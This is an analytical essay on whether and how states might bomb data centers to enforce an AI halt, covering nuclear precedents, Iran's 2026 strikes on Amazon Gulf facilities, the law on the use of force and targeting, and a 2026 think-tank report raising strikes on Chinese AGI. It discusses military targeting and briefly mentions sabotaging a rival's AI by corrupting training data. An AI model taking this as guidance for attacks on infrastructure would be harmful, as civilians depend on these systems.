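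States have planned attacks on the nuclear programs of countries that already had nuclear weapons, but there is no record of a serious attack. The Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear sites during a border crisis in 1969, five years after China's first test, but decided against it. This is the closest precedent for the strike on a nuclear power that Yudkowsky describes.

Iraq, Syria and Iran, by contrast, were members of the treaty when Israel bombed them. Two of them were secretly breaking its rules or planning to, so membership was hardly the reason for the strikes. A government deciding whether to join an AI agreement might still notice that the states which armed themselves outside the treaty fared better than those which joined and cheated. Iran's experience at Isfahan could also make such a government wary of declaring its own sites.

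### How far the comparison reaches

**Speed of rebuilding.** A country that imports its AI chips resembles Syria, or Iraq after France refused to replace its reactor. One successful strike could end its program if suppliers refused to replace the chips. China is more like Iran because it has its own chip industry and many engineers. It could probably replace a data center in a couple of years, whereas Iraq took most of a decade to get one centrifuge working.

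A given bomb design needs as much plutonium now as it did in 1981, but training a model of a given capability takes fewer chips each year, at the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite. A strike that would set a nuclear program back two years would therefore set an AI program back less, unless the halt also stopped research on algorithms.

Satellites can find large data centers more easily than they could find Iraq's enrichment workshops, but that advantage is greatest before the first strike. After one raid, Saddam's engineers dispersed their work, disguised their buildings and masked the heat. A government that had lost a data center would have strong reason to do the same, spreading its computing across clusters too small to stand out.

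An attacker may also be able to see a facility without knowing what it can do. Estimates of Osirak's output differed by a factor of eight, even though the reactor's design was known and foreign technicians were on site. An attacker judging an unfinished AI model from outside would know far less.

Iran's missing uranium is the nearest nuclear equivalent to a trained model. Both are the valuable product of a large, vulnerable plant, and both are small enough to move before a strike. But a model's weights, unlike uranium, can be copied. Inspectors could confirm that they had found all 440 kilograms of the uranium, but if they found nine copies of a model, they could not be sure there was no tenth. Timing therefore matters much more in bombing a data center than in bombing an enrichment plant, which remains a useful target after it has produced its first batch.

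Attackers have bombed nuclear sites despite their civilian status, whether or not the law allowed it. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor under international inspection, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr in the 1980s. Israel hurried to strike Osirak before it started up, to avoid releasing radioactive material. A data center holds nothing comparable, so an attacker could strike it at any stage without that risk.

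Unlike an unfinished reactor, a working data center may be running services people depend on, such as hospital records, payments and ordinary AI services, alongside a forbidden training run. MIRI's draft would let many such services keep running on specialized chips that could also train new models. An attacker could try to stop only the forbidden work with a cyberattack, but bombing the cooling plant would shut down everything in the building.

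## Iran's 2026 strikes on data centers in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near an Amazon data center in Bahrain and damaged it. In *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*, Dennis Murphy writes that spies and hackers had long targeted data centers, but no country had deliberately attacked commercial ones in wartime before. He is less sure that Iran meant to hit the one in Bahrain.

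These attacks and the ones that followed are the best available evidence of what happens when a government bombs data centers. They are an imperfect guide to enforcing a halt because Iran was not trying to stop anyone from developing AI. The drones hit older buildings that ran ordinary cloud services. Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat* pointed out that the Gulf's giant AI campuses were still under construction in the spring.

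### The damage

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents computers and storage to other organizations. It divides each of its regions into zones so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The attack crippled two of the three zones in the UAE region.

404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* reported that AWS first told customers that "objects" had struck a data center, "creating sparks and fire", and that the fire department had shut off the power. The next day AWS named drones as the cause, in a notice preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The strikes had caused structural damage and cut power, and water from the firefighting had done further damage in some places. AWS expected a long recovery.

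The attacks disrupted about 60 AWS services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. They included the basic services for storing files, running databases and renting computing power, which many others depend on. The third UAE zone kept running, but some of its services faltered because they relied on the other two zones.

On April 30 AWS said that repairs would take several more months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. In mid-September AWS gave up on recovering data that customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones, and the Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). AWS was replacing equipment but gave no date for reopening. A copy of AWS's notice on StatusGator lists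 the third UAE zone, which had worked normally in March, among those AWS was still trying to recover.

CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* called the initial damage moderate. An outage of more than six months is long for moderate damage, and suggests that even a limited strike could delay a data center considerably. But Iran attacked Bahrain again while AWS was trying to recover, and the risk of more attacks may have slowed the work. A country at peace could perhaps repair a similar building much faster.

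### Where the computing went

AWS advised customers from the start to restore their backups in other regions, in the United States, Europe or Asia. It said that most had done so by September. But when the software company Kong tried to move its service from the UAE to Bahrain on March 2, it found that critical AWS services were failing there too. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) records that the company then set up a temporary version that customers could connect to but not reconfigure.

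For most customers, then, the strikes interrupted their computing and moved it to another continent. A bank's website can move if it has a copy of its data and a modest number of spare computers elsewhere, but a developer could move a training run as easily only if it had a saved copy of the model and thousands of AI chips together at another site.

Suppose a developer is training a model in a 90-day run on 100,000 chips and stores a copy of the model in another country every night. An air strike destroys the data center on day 60. The developer loses at most a day's work and, with another 100,000 chips, could finish in about a month. With 10,000 chips, the rest of the run would take about 300 days.

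Without a halt, the developer might be able to rent the chips, though a shortage of capacity could make that difficult. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people do not realize how scarce capacity is. MIRI's draft agreement would bar members from letting the developer finish the run on their chips. A strike on a country's only large data center might therefore end the run, but only because the controls on chips had already ruled out the alternatives. A country with dozens of large sites, such as the United States or China, could continue the run at another one.

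### Banks, taxis and food

Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the attacks caused failures in banking and payments. The attacks also disrupted ride-hailing, food delivery and business software. The foreign policy magazine Responsible Statecraft reported that people in the Gulf could not pay for taxis, get into their bank accounts or order food.

The strikes' harm to civilians is much better documented than any military gain. Nobody outside the US military knows whether the strikes hurt it. The military used AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude but did not disclose any effect on its operations, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

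A strike on a site used only to train AI would presumably disrupt daily life less than a strike on an ordinary cloud data center. The two kinds of site also differ physically. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College explain in *Data Center Warfare*, published by the Modern War Institute in June 2026, that a rack of AI hardware can draw more than 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a conventional rack. They add, however, that many operators are converting conventional data centers to hold both kinds of hardware. MIRI's draft could increase this mixing, because many chips at its monitored sites would keep serving the public.

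If a coalition tried sanctions first, hospitals and banks would have weeks to move their systems elsewhere, whereas AWS's customers had to move theirs after the drones had struck. The developer could use the same weeks to send copies of its model abroad.

### Iran's reasons and its later threats

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) claimed responsibility for the March strikes and said the data centers supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. But researchers at the website Just Security, whom Murphy quotes, noted that the United States requires cloud companies to keep government and military data on American soil or on Defense Department bases. Moving it to the Gulf would have required special authorization, and the researchers knew of none. People also dispute whether military work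 makes a commercial data center a lawful target.

Murphy suspects Iran may have chosen the buildings partly because they were easy to hit. Vogt and Kollars think Iran had a broader aim of punishing important American companies and the local organizations that relied on them, and warning that more attacks would follow if it did not get its way.

Goldman's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reported that early in the war the IRGC published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that it planned to strike, including some belonging to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. About a month after the first strikes, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reported that Iran hit Amazon in Bahrain again, a day after threatening American technology companies by name.

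According to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026), the IRGC threatened on April 3 to attack Stargate, the AI campus planned for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, if the United States bombed Iranian power plants. A truce on April 8 stopped the fighting for three months.

In July President Trump declared the ceasefire over, and American forces struck Iran on ten consecutive nights. On July 21 the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's main data center in Bahrain with cruise missiles (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). Satellite images confirmed damage at two Amazon sites there but did not show how bad it was (Drecksler, 2026, *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles*). Iranian state media described the attack as a response to the American bombing of a nuclear plant under construction at Darkhovin (Tom's Hardware,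 *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*).

The latest threat came on November 30, when Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said in an interview that if the United States resumed its strikes, Iran could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" by attacking American-linked data centers in the region (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). He was referring to data centers that companies are building for AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*.

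Rezaei's threat, like the one in MIRI's draft, is meant to deter. Under MIRI's draft, a government that defied a halt could save its data center by giving up the chips, but nothing Amazon did about AI would have protected its buildings, because Iran was using them to put pressure on Washington. That pressure seems to have achieved little by July, when the United States resumed bombing despite the threats Iran had made in the spring.

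Advocates of a halt have more reason to worry about the exchange over Darkhovin. Iran said it hit a data center in a third country in response to an attack on a nuclear site. It has no nuclear weapons, but it could still strike something valuable to a much stronger enemy. If a coalition bombed a country's data center, that country could retaliate against the coalition's own data centers, and the declared sites in MIRI's draft would be easy to identify. Losing them would not bring superintelligence any closer, but it would harm the civilians who depended on them, possibly in countries that had no part in the decision to strike.

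### Did the strikes widen the war?

Both sides soon targeted data centers. According to CSIS, a strike on March 11 hit one in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, an Iranian bank. By Goldman's count, Iran and the United States had together attacked at least five in the region by early August. He describes the American attack on an Iranian data center as a response to Iran's attacks.

The UAE and Bahrain also suffered from a war that Gulf governments had lobbied Washington to prevent. But it is hard to blame the data center strikes for spreading it, because Iran was also firing at refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions in neighboring countries and would surely have drawn them in anyway. When the United States resumed its attacks in July, its military said the aim was to protect commercial shipping.

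Because Iran struck the data centers during a war already under way, the strikes don't show whether bombing one in peacetime would start a war. They also show little about what would follow an attack on a nuclear power. Although Amazon is an American company, the buildings were in two small countries without nuclear weapons. Vogt and Kollars expect their location to protect data centers inside the United States or China from all but the most aggressive attacks. Yudkowsky's proposal would require such attacks if either country refused to stop.

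### Building after the attacks

Pure DC, a London data center developer, paused its investment in the Middle East after an attack damaged one of its sites. *Drone Strikes on Data Centers Spook Big Tech, Halting Middle East Projects* (2026) quoted its chief executive in April: "No one's going to run into a burning building, so to speak." Goldman found that insurance had become much more expensive and that some insurers would not take the risk.

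In May, *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argued that Iran had failed to end the region's AI ambitions. Construction has continued since, and Saudi Arabia and Oman are still committing to very large data centers. However, The Washington Post's *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* describes higher costs and risks for the American partners these projects need.

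The UAE's flagship project looks less certain. OpenAI was to be the first tenant of a 5-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi and eventually take a fifth of it, but by September it had not signed a lease, according to *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI did not comment, and the war may not be the only reason it had not signed.

This hesitation may matter as much to a halt as the damage does. If the possibility of a strike scares off lenders, insurers and foreign tenants, a credible threat could slow private building in a country outside the agreement before any strike took place. The threat would have less effect on a government that funded its own data center and did not care about insurance.

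The attacks have also raised the question of how to protect data centers. According to the Arab Gulf States Institute, AWS designed its physical security mainly to keep out intruders, not to withstand drones. An insurance executive told Goldman that not much can be done to harden such large buildings, which leaves companies relying on spare capacity elsewhere. The UAE is considering putting data centers underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

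American policy has moved slowly. CSIS called for a US deterrence policy that covers data as well as lives. In June the American Security Project complained in *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) that data centers were still not formally designated as critical infrastructure, a status that would trigger federal coordination. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, found American efforts poorly coordinated. She wanted the government to extend its planned missile defense system, Golden Dome, to AI data centers, but it had not done so by August. Some of the measures she describes, such as the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, predate the attacks.

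Balents also reports that the Pentagon is designing its next cloud contract to spread AI over many locations, including contested ones, so that it does not depend on a few fixed sites. This is sensible protection against an enemy like Iran, but if governments also dispersed the chips they use for training, a halt would become harder to inspect and enforce.

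## Would a strike on a data center be lawful?

Lawyers ask two questions about an air strike, whether the attacker may use force against that country at all and whether it may hit that particular building. A government can satisfy one set of rules and break the other. Iran's attacks in the Gulf prompted much of the legal writing on data centers as targets. The older arguments about nuclear sites are the closest guides on the right to use force.

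### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or independence. The Charter has two main exceptions. Under Chapter VII, the Security Council can authorize military action if it finds a threat to the peace and considers sanctions inadequate. Under Article 51, a state may defend itself or another state "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Although the Charter doesn't say so, a government may also consent to foreign force on its own territory.

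An International Court of Justice opinion, quoted in *Intervention by invitation and the scope of state consent* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2023), says that threatening force is illegal if using it would be. So if bombing a data center would be illegal, the public warning that Yudkowsky and MIRI want would also violate the UN Charter, even if everyone complied and no strike took place.

### How close an attack must be

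Read literally, Article 51 allows a state to use force in self-defense only after it has been attacked. The law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell still reads it that way. In the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, she says the rule does not allow a state to strike to pre-empt an attack that is not yet under way.

Most lawyers accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent, and they trace the test to the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that supplied rebels in Canada. In December 1837 British forces crossed into New York and burned the ship. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain also had to show that it had used no more force than that need justified. A strike on a training run that lasts for months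 would be hard to justify under this test, because the attacking state would have time to deliberate.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States claimed a broader right to strike first. Its 2002 National Security Strategy argued that terrorists and "rogue states" could use weapons of mass destruction without warning, so the concept of an imminent threat had to change. The greater the threat, it said, the stronger the case for acting first, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". Advocates of a halt reason similarly about superintelligence.

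Michael Schmitt, who teaches at the US Military Academy at West Point, defends a narrower version in Articles of War's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). He would let a state strike before an attack is imminent in the ordinary sense if the enemy has committed itself to attacking, has the capability, and will soon be impossible to stop. He calls the third condition the "last window of opportunity". If any of the three is missing, he considers the strike preventive, and therefore illegal without the Security Council's approval.

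### How states judged Osirak and Iran

Israel defended its 1981 raid on Osirak as anticipatory self-defense. Twelve days after the raid, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981) condemned it as a "clear violation" of the Charter, called on Israel not to repeat or threaten such attacks, and recognized Iraq's right to redress, but imposed no sanctions. All 15 members, including the United States, voted in favor, according to the Council's voting record.

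The Council noted that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, and that the inspectors were satisfied. It called the raid a serious threat to the whole inspection system and affirmed every state's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. A country that was bombed after opening its data centers to inspectors could make most of the same arguments. It would get less sympathy if it had shut inspectors out, but Article 2(4) would still protect it.

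Governments were more divided over Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025. The United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Saudi Arabia condemned it, while the United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself, according to Cohen and Shany's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* in Just Security. The Security Council passed no resolution like Resolution 487, and the United States, which soon joined the attack, could have vetoed one.

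Israel itself made no clear legal claim. Just Security noted that Israel's June 17 letter to the Council did not expressly invoke self-defense or Article 51, although it said Israel was acting to defend its "very existence".

Scholars disagreed about the facts and about the rule:

- Marko Milanovic called the attack "almost certainly illegal", in an essay quoted by Middle East Eye. He wrote that most international lawyers consider it untenable to use force against a threat that is still in the future.
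- Terry Gill, a retired professor of military law, reached the same result in Articles of War's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025). He saw no sign that Iran was preparing a nuclear attack, and pointed out that negotiations were still going on.
- Schmitt thought lawyers could reasonably argue either side, but only by reading each of his three conditions generously could they find the attack lawful.
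- Cohen and Shany agreed that preventive self-defense is illegal. They defended the attack on different grounds, as an escalation in a war that Iran and its allies had already been fighting against Israel since 2023.

A group of scholars also signed a petition on Völkerrechtsblog calling both the Israeli and the American strikes illegal. The argument resumed with the 2026 war. Milanovic told Middle East Eye that Iran had not been about to attack, even under the broadest understanding of imminence. The Israeli think tank JPPI argued in *Yes, Israel’s war with Iran is legal* that the war was lawful self-defense after decades of proxy war and direct missile attacks.

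The most favorable arguments for bombing Iran relied on facts that would normally be missing from the case for striking a data center. Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in 2024, its leaders had called for Israel's destruction, and inspectors had just found it in breach of its obligations. Lawyers could not agree that this was enough, and a coalition would find it much harder to justify bombing a country that had attacked and threatened nobody.

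### Is building a dangerous AI an armed attack?

Two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, asked in Articles of War's *Attacking Big Data* whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI development. They concluded that the development itself is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack or a use of force, which rules out self-defense as a response. However, they were considering military and economic competition, not an AI that might kill everyone.

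Schmitt's test shows where the extinction argument helps and where it doesn't:

| Condition | Iran, June 2025 | A forbidden training run |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to attack | Leaders had long called for Israel's destruction | The government wants medicines, profits or power, and expects no catastrophe |
| Capability | No bomb, but uranium close to weapons grade | No dangerous AI yet, and no reliable way to predict one |
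| Last chance to stop it | Disputed, since talks were due two days later | Plausible, since a finished model can be copied |

The main obstacle is the first condition, an armed attack. An armed attack is an act by one party against another, whereas Yudkowsky fears a disaster that the builders do not intend. Similarly, a country with a badly run virus laboratory may endanger the world without attacking anyone.

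An advocate could answer that the attacker would be the AI. Since 2001 the United States and some other countries have claimed a right to strike armed groups inside states that are unwilling or unable to stop them, and a superintelligence that set out to kill people would seem even more dangerous than those groups. But the coalition has to bomb the data center before the superintelligence exists. Even Schmitt, who is more permissive than most, writes that no state may use force without the Security Council's authorization "solely because another State is about to acquire a threatening capability".

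Another defense in international law, necessity, fits the extinction argument better because it does not require an enemy. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, necessity can sometimes excuse a state for breaking an obligation if that was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. The defense does not cover breaches of peremptory rules, the few rules that states may never set aside. Lawyers usually give the ban on aggression as an example of such a rule, so necessity would probably not excuse an air strike either.

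### A member that cheats

The legal case for a strike is strongest against a country that has joined the halt, because it may have agreed to the strike in advance. *Consent-Based Humanitarian Intervention* (Hathaway, Brower and colleagues, 2013) proposes treaties in which a state allows its neighbors to intervene later if mass atrocities break out. Article 4(h) of the African Union's founding treaty already lets the Union intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity.

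Buchan and Tsagourias think an intervention with valid consent falls outside Article 2(4), as long as the intervening state stays within the limits of that consent. On that view, a strike that met Article XII's conditions would not violate the Charter. A strike on weak evidence, or one that did more damage than necessary, would exceed the consent and be illegal.

Other lawyers doubt that a treaty can do so much. Article 53 of the Charter forbids regional organizations from taking enforcement action without the Security Council's authorization. Afronomicslaw's *Intervention in Response to Atrocities* says this seems to require the Council's approval before the African Union acts, though states could change the rule if enough of them practiced and accepted a different one. Mageste Castelar Campos (2020) argues instead that treaty-based interventions are not enforcement action in this sense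 and are generally lawful under certain conditions. MIRI's coalition would be global, so Article 53 might not cover it directly, but it is hard to see why a global alliance should need less permission than a regional one.

The answer also determines whether Article XII could be applied despite Article 103, which makes the Charter prevail over any conflicting treaty. If consent takes a strike outside the ban on force, the two treaties do not conflict. If it doesn't, the Charter prevails, and the members' promise not to treat a strike as aggression has no legal effect.

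Consent given in advance is also easy to abuse. In a 1960 treaty, Cyprus accepted that Britain, Greece and Turkey could act to restore its constitutional order. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974, and its troops are still there. A government facing a strike will also say that it no longer consents, and lawyers disagree about whether its earlier consent is still valid.

Scher and colleagues could strengthen their position by redrafting Article XII to include each member's explicit consent to force on its own territory. The article currently rests on self-defense, which is the weaker argument.

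### A country that never joined

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The members of a halt can forbid themselves to train large models, but they can't forbid outsiders to do so or authorize each other to bomb them. Article XII therefore adds nothing to whatever right of self-defense the members had before they signed it. If they relied on it anyway, their obligations under the UN Charter would prevail under Article 103 of the Charter.

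Threatening an outsider until it joins would not solve the problem, because Article 52 of the same convention voids a treaty obtained by an illegal threat of force. A country that signed because the coalition threatened to bomb its data centers could later argue that it had never been a member.

To justify attacking a state that has left the agreement, Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006. But the Council imposed those sanctions under the UN Charter, which still bound North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Council did not authorize force. Scher and colleagues also cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. The United States and Britain justified that campaign by citing older Council resolutions, but Russia and China rejected that argument.

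These precedents point to the Security Council as the best legal route. UN members must carry out its decisions whether or not they have joined any other agreement. The Council needs to find only a threat to the peace, not an armed attack, and it can define such a threat broadly. In 2014 it called the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to the peace. It could do the same for unauthorized superintelligence, order every country to observe the limits, and authorize force if sanctions failed.

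A Security Council resolution authorizing force would need nine of the 15 votes and no veto. A coalition led by the United States and China would include two of the five countries with a veto, and would have to persuade the other three, Britain, France and Russia, at least to abstain. MIRI's draft agreement leaves an appeal to the Council until a crisis, but the agreement's members would be in a much stronger legal position if they obtained a resolution when the halt began, before anyone had defied it.

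Without the Council, members could still use milder measures. They may generally refuse to sell chips to a country, and some sabotage may also be lawful. Corn and Jensen think that corrupting the data used to train a rival's AI would probably not amount to force. Depending on the saboteur's aim, it could still break the separate rule against coercing a state in matters that are its own to decide. They suggest that carefully designed operations could avoid breaking either rule.

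Under their distinction, an attacker who quietly slows a rival down may escape the rule against coercion, but a coalition that sabotages a country to make it abandon AI development is openly trying to dictate its policy. The public warnings that advocates favor would make the coercion easier to prove. Physical destruction is legally riskier because it could count as a use of force. Many lawyers think Stuxnet was a use of force because it broke machinery, though Corn and Jensen note that no state has officially said so.

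### A permanent member of the Security Council

The United States and China could each veto Security Council action against their own data centers, as could Britain, France and Russia against theirs. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force under Chapter VII.

In 1950, when the Soviet Union was blocking the Security Council over Korea, the General Assembly claimed the power to recommend collective action itself. It could use that power to recommend a strike on a data center, which would give the strike some political legitimacy. But most lawyers think a recommendation cannot make an otherwise illegal strike legal.

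Self-defense would be the attackers' only remaining legal argument, and they would have to persuade other countries that a training run in Nevada or Inner Mongolia was an armed attack. A court would probably never decide whether they were right. Milanovic told DW that most disputes over the use of force never reach court because they are too political or too large. If a court did rule, the winner would have to ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, and the veto would also apply there.

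### Should the law adapt?

One argument for change is that the Charter's drafters, who signed it in June 1945, six weeks before Hiroshima, could not have foreseen a machine that might kill everyone without any government wanting it to. In *Interpreting the Law of Self-Defense* (Articles of War, 2025), Schmitt argues that states may reinterpret a vague rule when circumstances change in ways its drafters did not foresee. States are already doing this for cyberattacks, which some governments now say can count as armed attacks even if they cause only economic damage.

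Schmitt adds that the worse the possible harm, the more uncertainty a state may accept before acting. He warns that states will eventually ignore a law that stops them from protecting themselves, and that this may do more damage than adapting the law. An advocate of a halt can add that a law meant to save later generations from war has little point if obeying it ensures human extinction.

But Schmitt says the state has to act in good faith, respect the purpose of the rule, and offer an interpretation that isn't absurd. A coalition that had stopped its own training could show good faith more easily than a government that was still racing to build advanced AI. Respecting the rule's purpose is harder, because Schmitt thinks purely preventive force upsets the balance between security and peace that the law exists to keep.

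Gill opposes even Schmitt's extension. He argues that if a state may act against an attack that might come at some unknown time, self-defense becomes almost the same as preventive war. He finds no new right to use force against dangerous weapons programs in the record of Osirak and Syria. Because the ban on force is a peremptory rule, nearly all states would have to accept an exception, which he considers very unlikely.

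AI would strain the rule more than nuclear weapons do, because nearly every rich country has large data centers and outsiders could rarely disprove a government's claim that it feared another country's.

Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, gave another answer to the American doctrine of 2002. As quoted on iranians.global, he said governments with good evidence for preventive action should take that evidence to the Security Council. If the Council refused, there would "by definition" be time to try persuasion, deterrence and containment, and to consider force again later. Advocates of a halt would deny that there was time, because a veto would not slow the training of an AI system.

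Gill describes a middle course, in which states keep the ban on the use of force but occasionally forgive a breach. His possible examples are the American blockade of Cuba in 1962, NATO's bombing over Kosovo in 1999 and Israel's strike on Syria in 2007. In each case, he says, a negotiated solution was very unlikely, and the attackers used no more force than the emergency required.

A single strike on a small country's data center might be tolerated in the same way if sanctions and an offer of equal membership had already failed. Tolerance seems better than a new legal right because the attackers would have to justify each strike and could not treat one as permission for the next. But they would have no assurance beforehand that a strike would be tolerated, and the threatened country could truthfully call the warning illegal.

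### Which data centers are lawful targets

The law of armed conflict governs how states fight, and it applies equally to the aggressor and the victim. An air strike by one state on another is generally enough to make it apply. Even a strike the Security Council authorized would have to comply with it.

An attacker may target only military objectives. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, an object qualifies only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A data center that stores military intelligence or runs military AI would normally qualify, but one that holds personnel files for park rangers would not.

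Experts differ on when a data center becomes a lawful target. The legal scholar Ioannis Kalpouzos told The Intercept (2026) that a center supporting the Pentagon's shared cloud contract "is targetable". Just Security says the particular building must serve the military, or be almost certain to do so, regardless of the contract. An attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian. Iran reportedly said it struck Amazon's sites to identify their role in supporting the enemy, but it had to establish that role before attacking. Neither Just Security nor ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) finds enough public evidence to call the Amazon strikes lawful.

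These rules create a serious problem for a halt. Suppose a company is training a powerful model to design medicines and run businesses, and its government has no military plans for it. The data center contributes nothing to military action, however dangerous the model may be. The attackers' aim is to prevent a catastrophe, which is not a military advantage in the usual sense. The data center therefore looks like a civilian object that nobody may attack. Consent or a Council resolution could make the use of force lawful without making this building a lawful target.

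The attackers could reply that any government would put a superintelligence to military use. But that is a guess, and future use counts only if it is planned. Their case would be much stronger if the army were paying for the training run. Just Security notes that having trained a military model in the past does not make a data center a target. The center must have some current or planned military use.

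### Proportionality and precautions

Many data centers serve both soldiers and civilians. If the military use is substantial enough, the whole building becomes a lawful target, but the attacker must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage it expects.

Suppose a tenth of a building's servers run military AI and the rest hold hospital and bank records. The United States and Israel would not count the loss of the civilian servers as civilian harm, because an air strike cannot separate them from the military ones. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count it. Under both views, the attacker must count expected harm to people in and around the building, and any foreseeable deaths from the loss of hospital records. It need not count a bank outage unless the outage leads to physical harm such as severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether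 a system that merely stops working counts as damaged, or whether the law protects civilian data itself.

The side effects are hard to foresee because outsiders seldom know what a data center hosts. When one burned in Strasbourg in 2021, more than 3.6 million web pages went offline, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). If the military has backups elsewhere, destroying one site gains the attacker little, so the same civilian harm is more likely to be excessive.

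The expected-loss test does not apply here, because a commander has to weigh civilian harm against a concrete and direct military advantage. The billions of lives that a strike might save from an accident are hard to count as either one.

Attackers must also take feasible precautions. In the Red Cross's view, they would have to use a cyberattack instead of a bomb if the cyberattack could disable the military servers and spare the others. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* explains that data center staff are civilians and may lose their protection from attack only if they take a direct part in hostilities. An engineer who trains a commercial model is not doing that, even if the coalition believes the work could end the world.

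The defending government must also do what is practicable to keep civilians away from the effects of attacks, for example by storing military data in separate buildings. South Korea has a dedicated military data center, and North Korea's 2017 attack on it did not affect civilian services. A party to MIRI's agreement that took Article XII seriously would have good reason to keep its hospital records away from its declared chip sites.

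## The 2026 think-tank report on stopping Chinese AGI and the reactions to it

People other than advocates of a halt have also discussed bombing data centers. On August 27, 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that advises the US government on defense and China, published *Superpowers and AGI*. The report considers how AGI might change the US-China rivalry and recommends, among other things, that the US government run a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to keep China from building AGI. A week later its author, Jacob Stokes, discussed extreme measures at an online event, and newspapers reported that he wanted Washington to consider military strikes. The next day a prominent Chinese commentator proposed answering any such strike with missiles aimed at the American homeland.

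Headlines called Stokes a former Obama administration official. He served on then-Vice President Joe Biden's national security staff, according to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Jacob Stokes Bio* (2024). He now works for CNAS and does not speak for the government. He writes about diplomacy with China as well as confrontation. Before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, he and his colleague Daniel Remler urged President Trump to talk to Xi Jinping about preventing accidents with military AI, according to CNAS's *Sharper* (2026).

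### What Stokes recommended and what he only raised

Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how each country might gain or lose power. He does not predict when AGI will arrive. He is fairly skeptical about how much a country would gain from AGI, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and influence, which he thinks could sometimes prove unworkable. He also writes that AGI is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be.

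Most of his nine recommendations are conventional, such as tracking progress in frontier AI and keeping American technology out of Chinese projects. The summary does not mention strikes, but the more detailed discussion does. The South China Morning Post covered that discussion in an article that The Star republished as *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). The table separates his recommendations, the options he raised, and what he said at the event.

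| Idea | Where it appears | How far Stokes goes |
|---|---|---|
| Open diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI | Report summary | Recommends it |
| Run an exercise on when and how to intervene | Report summary | Recommends it |
| Prepare to reverse engineer or steal Chinese AGI | Report summary | Recommends it in case China gets AGI first |
| Sabotage AGI through infiltrators or cyberattacks | Report, as quoted in the press | Describes it as something a lagging state could try |
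| Strike data centers, possibly before China has AGI | Report, as described in the press | Wants the government to consider it |
| Work out what intelligence would justify extreme measures | Online event | Wants agencies to begin |

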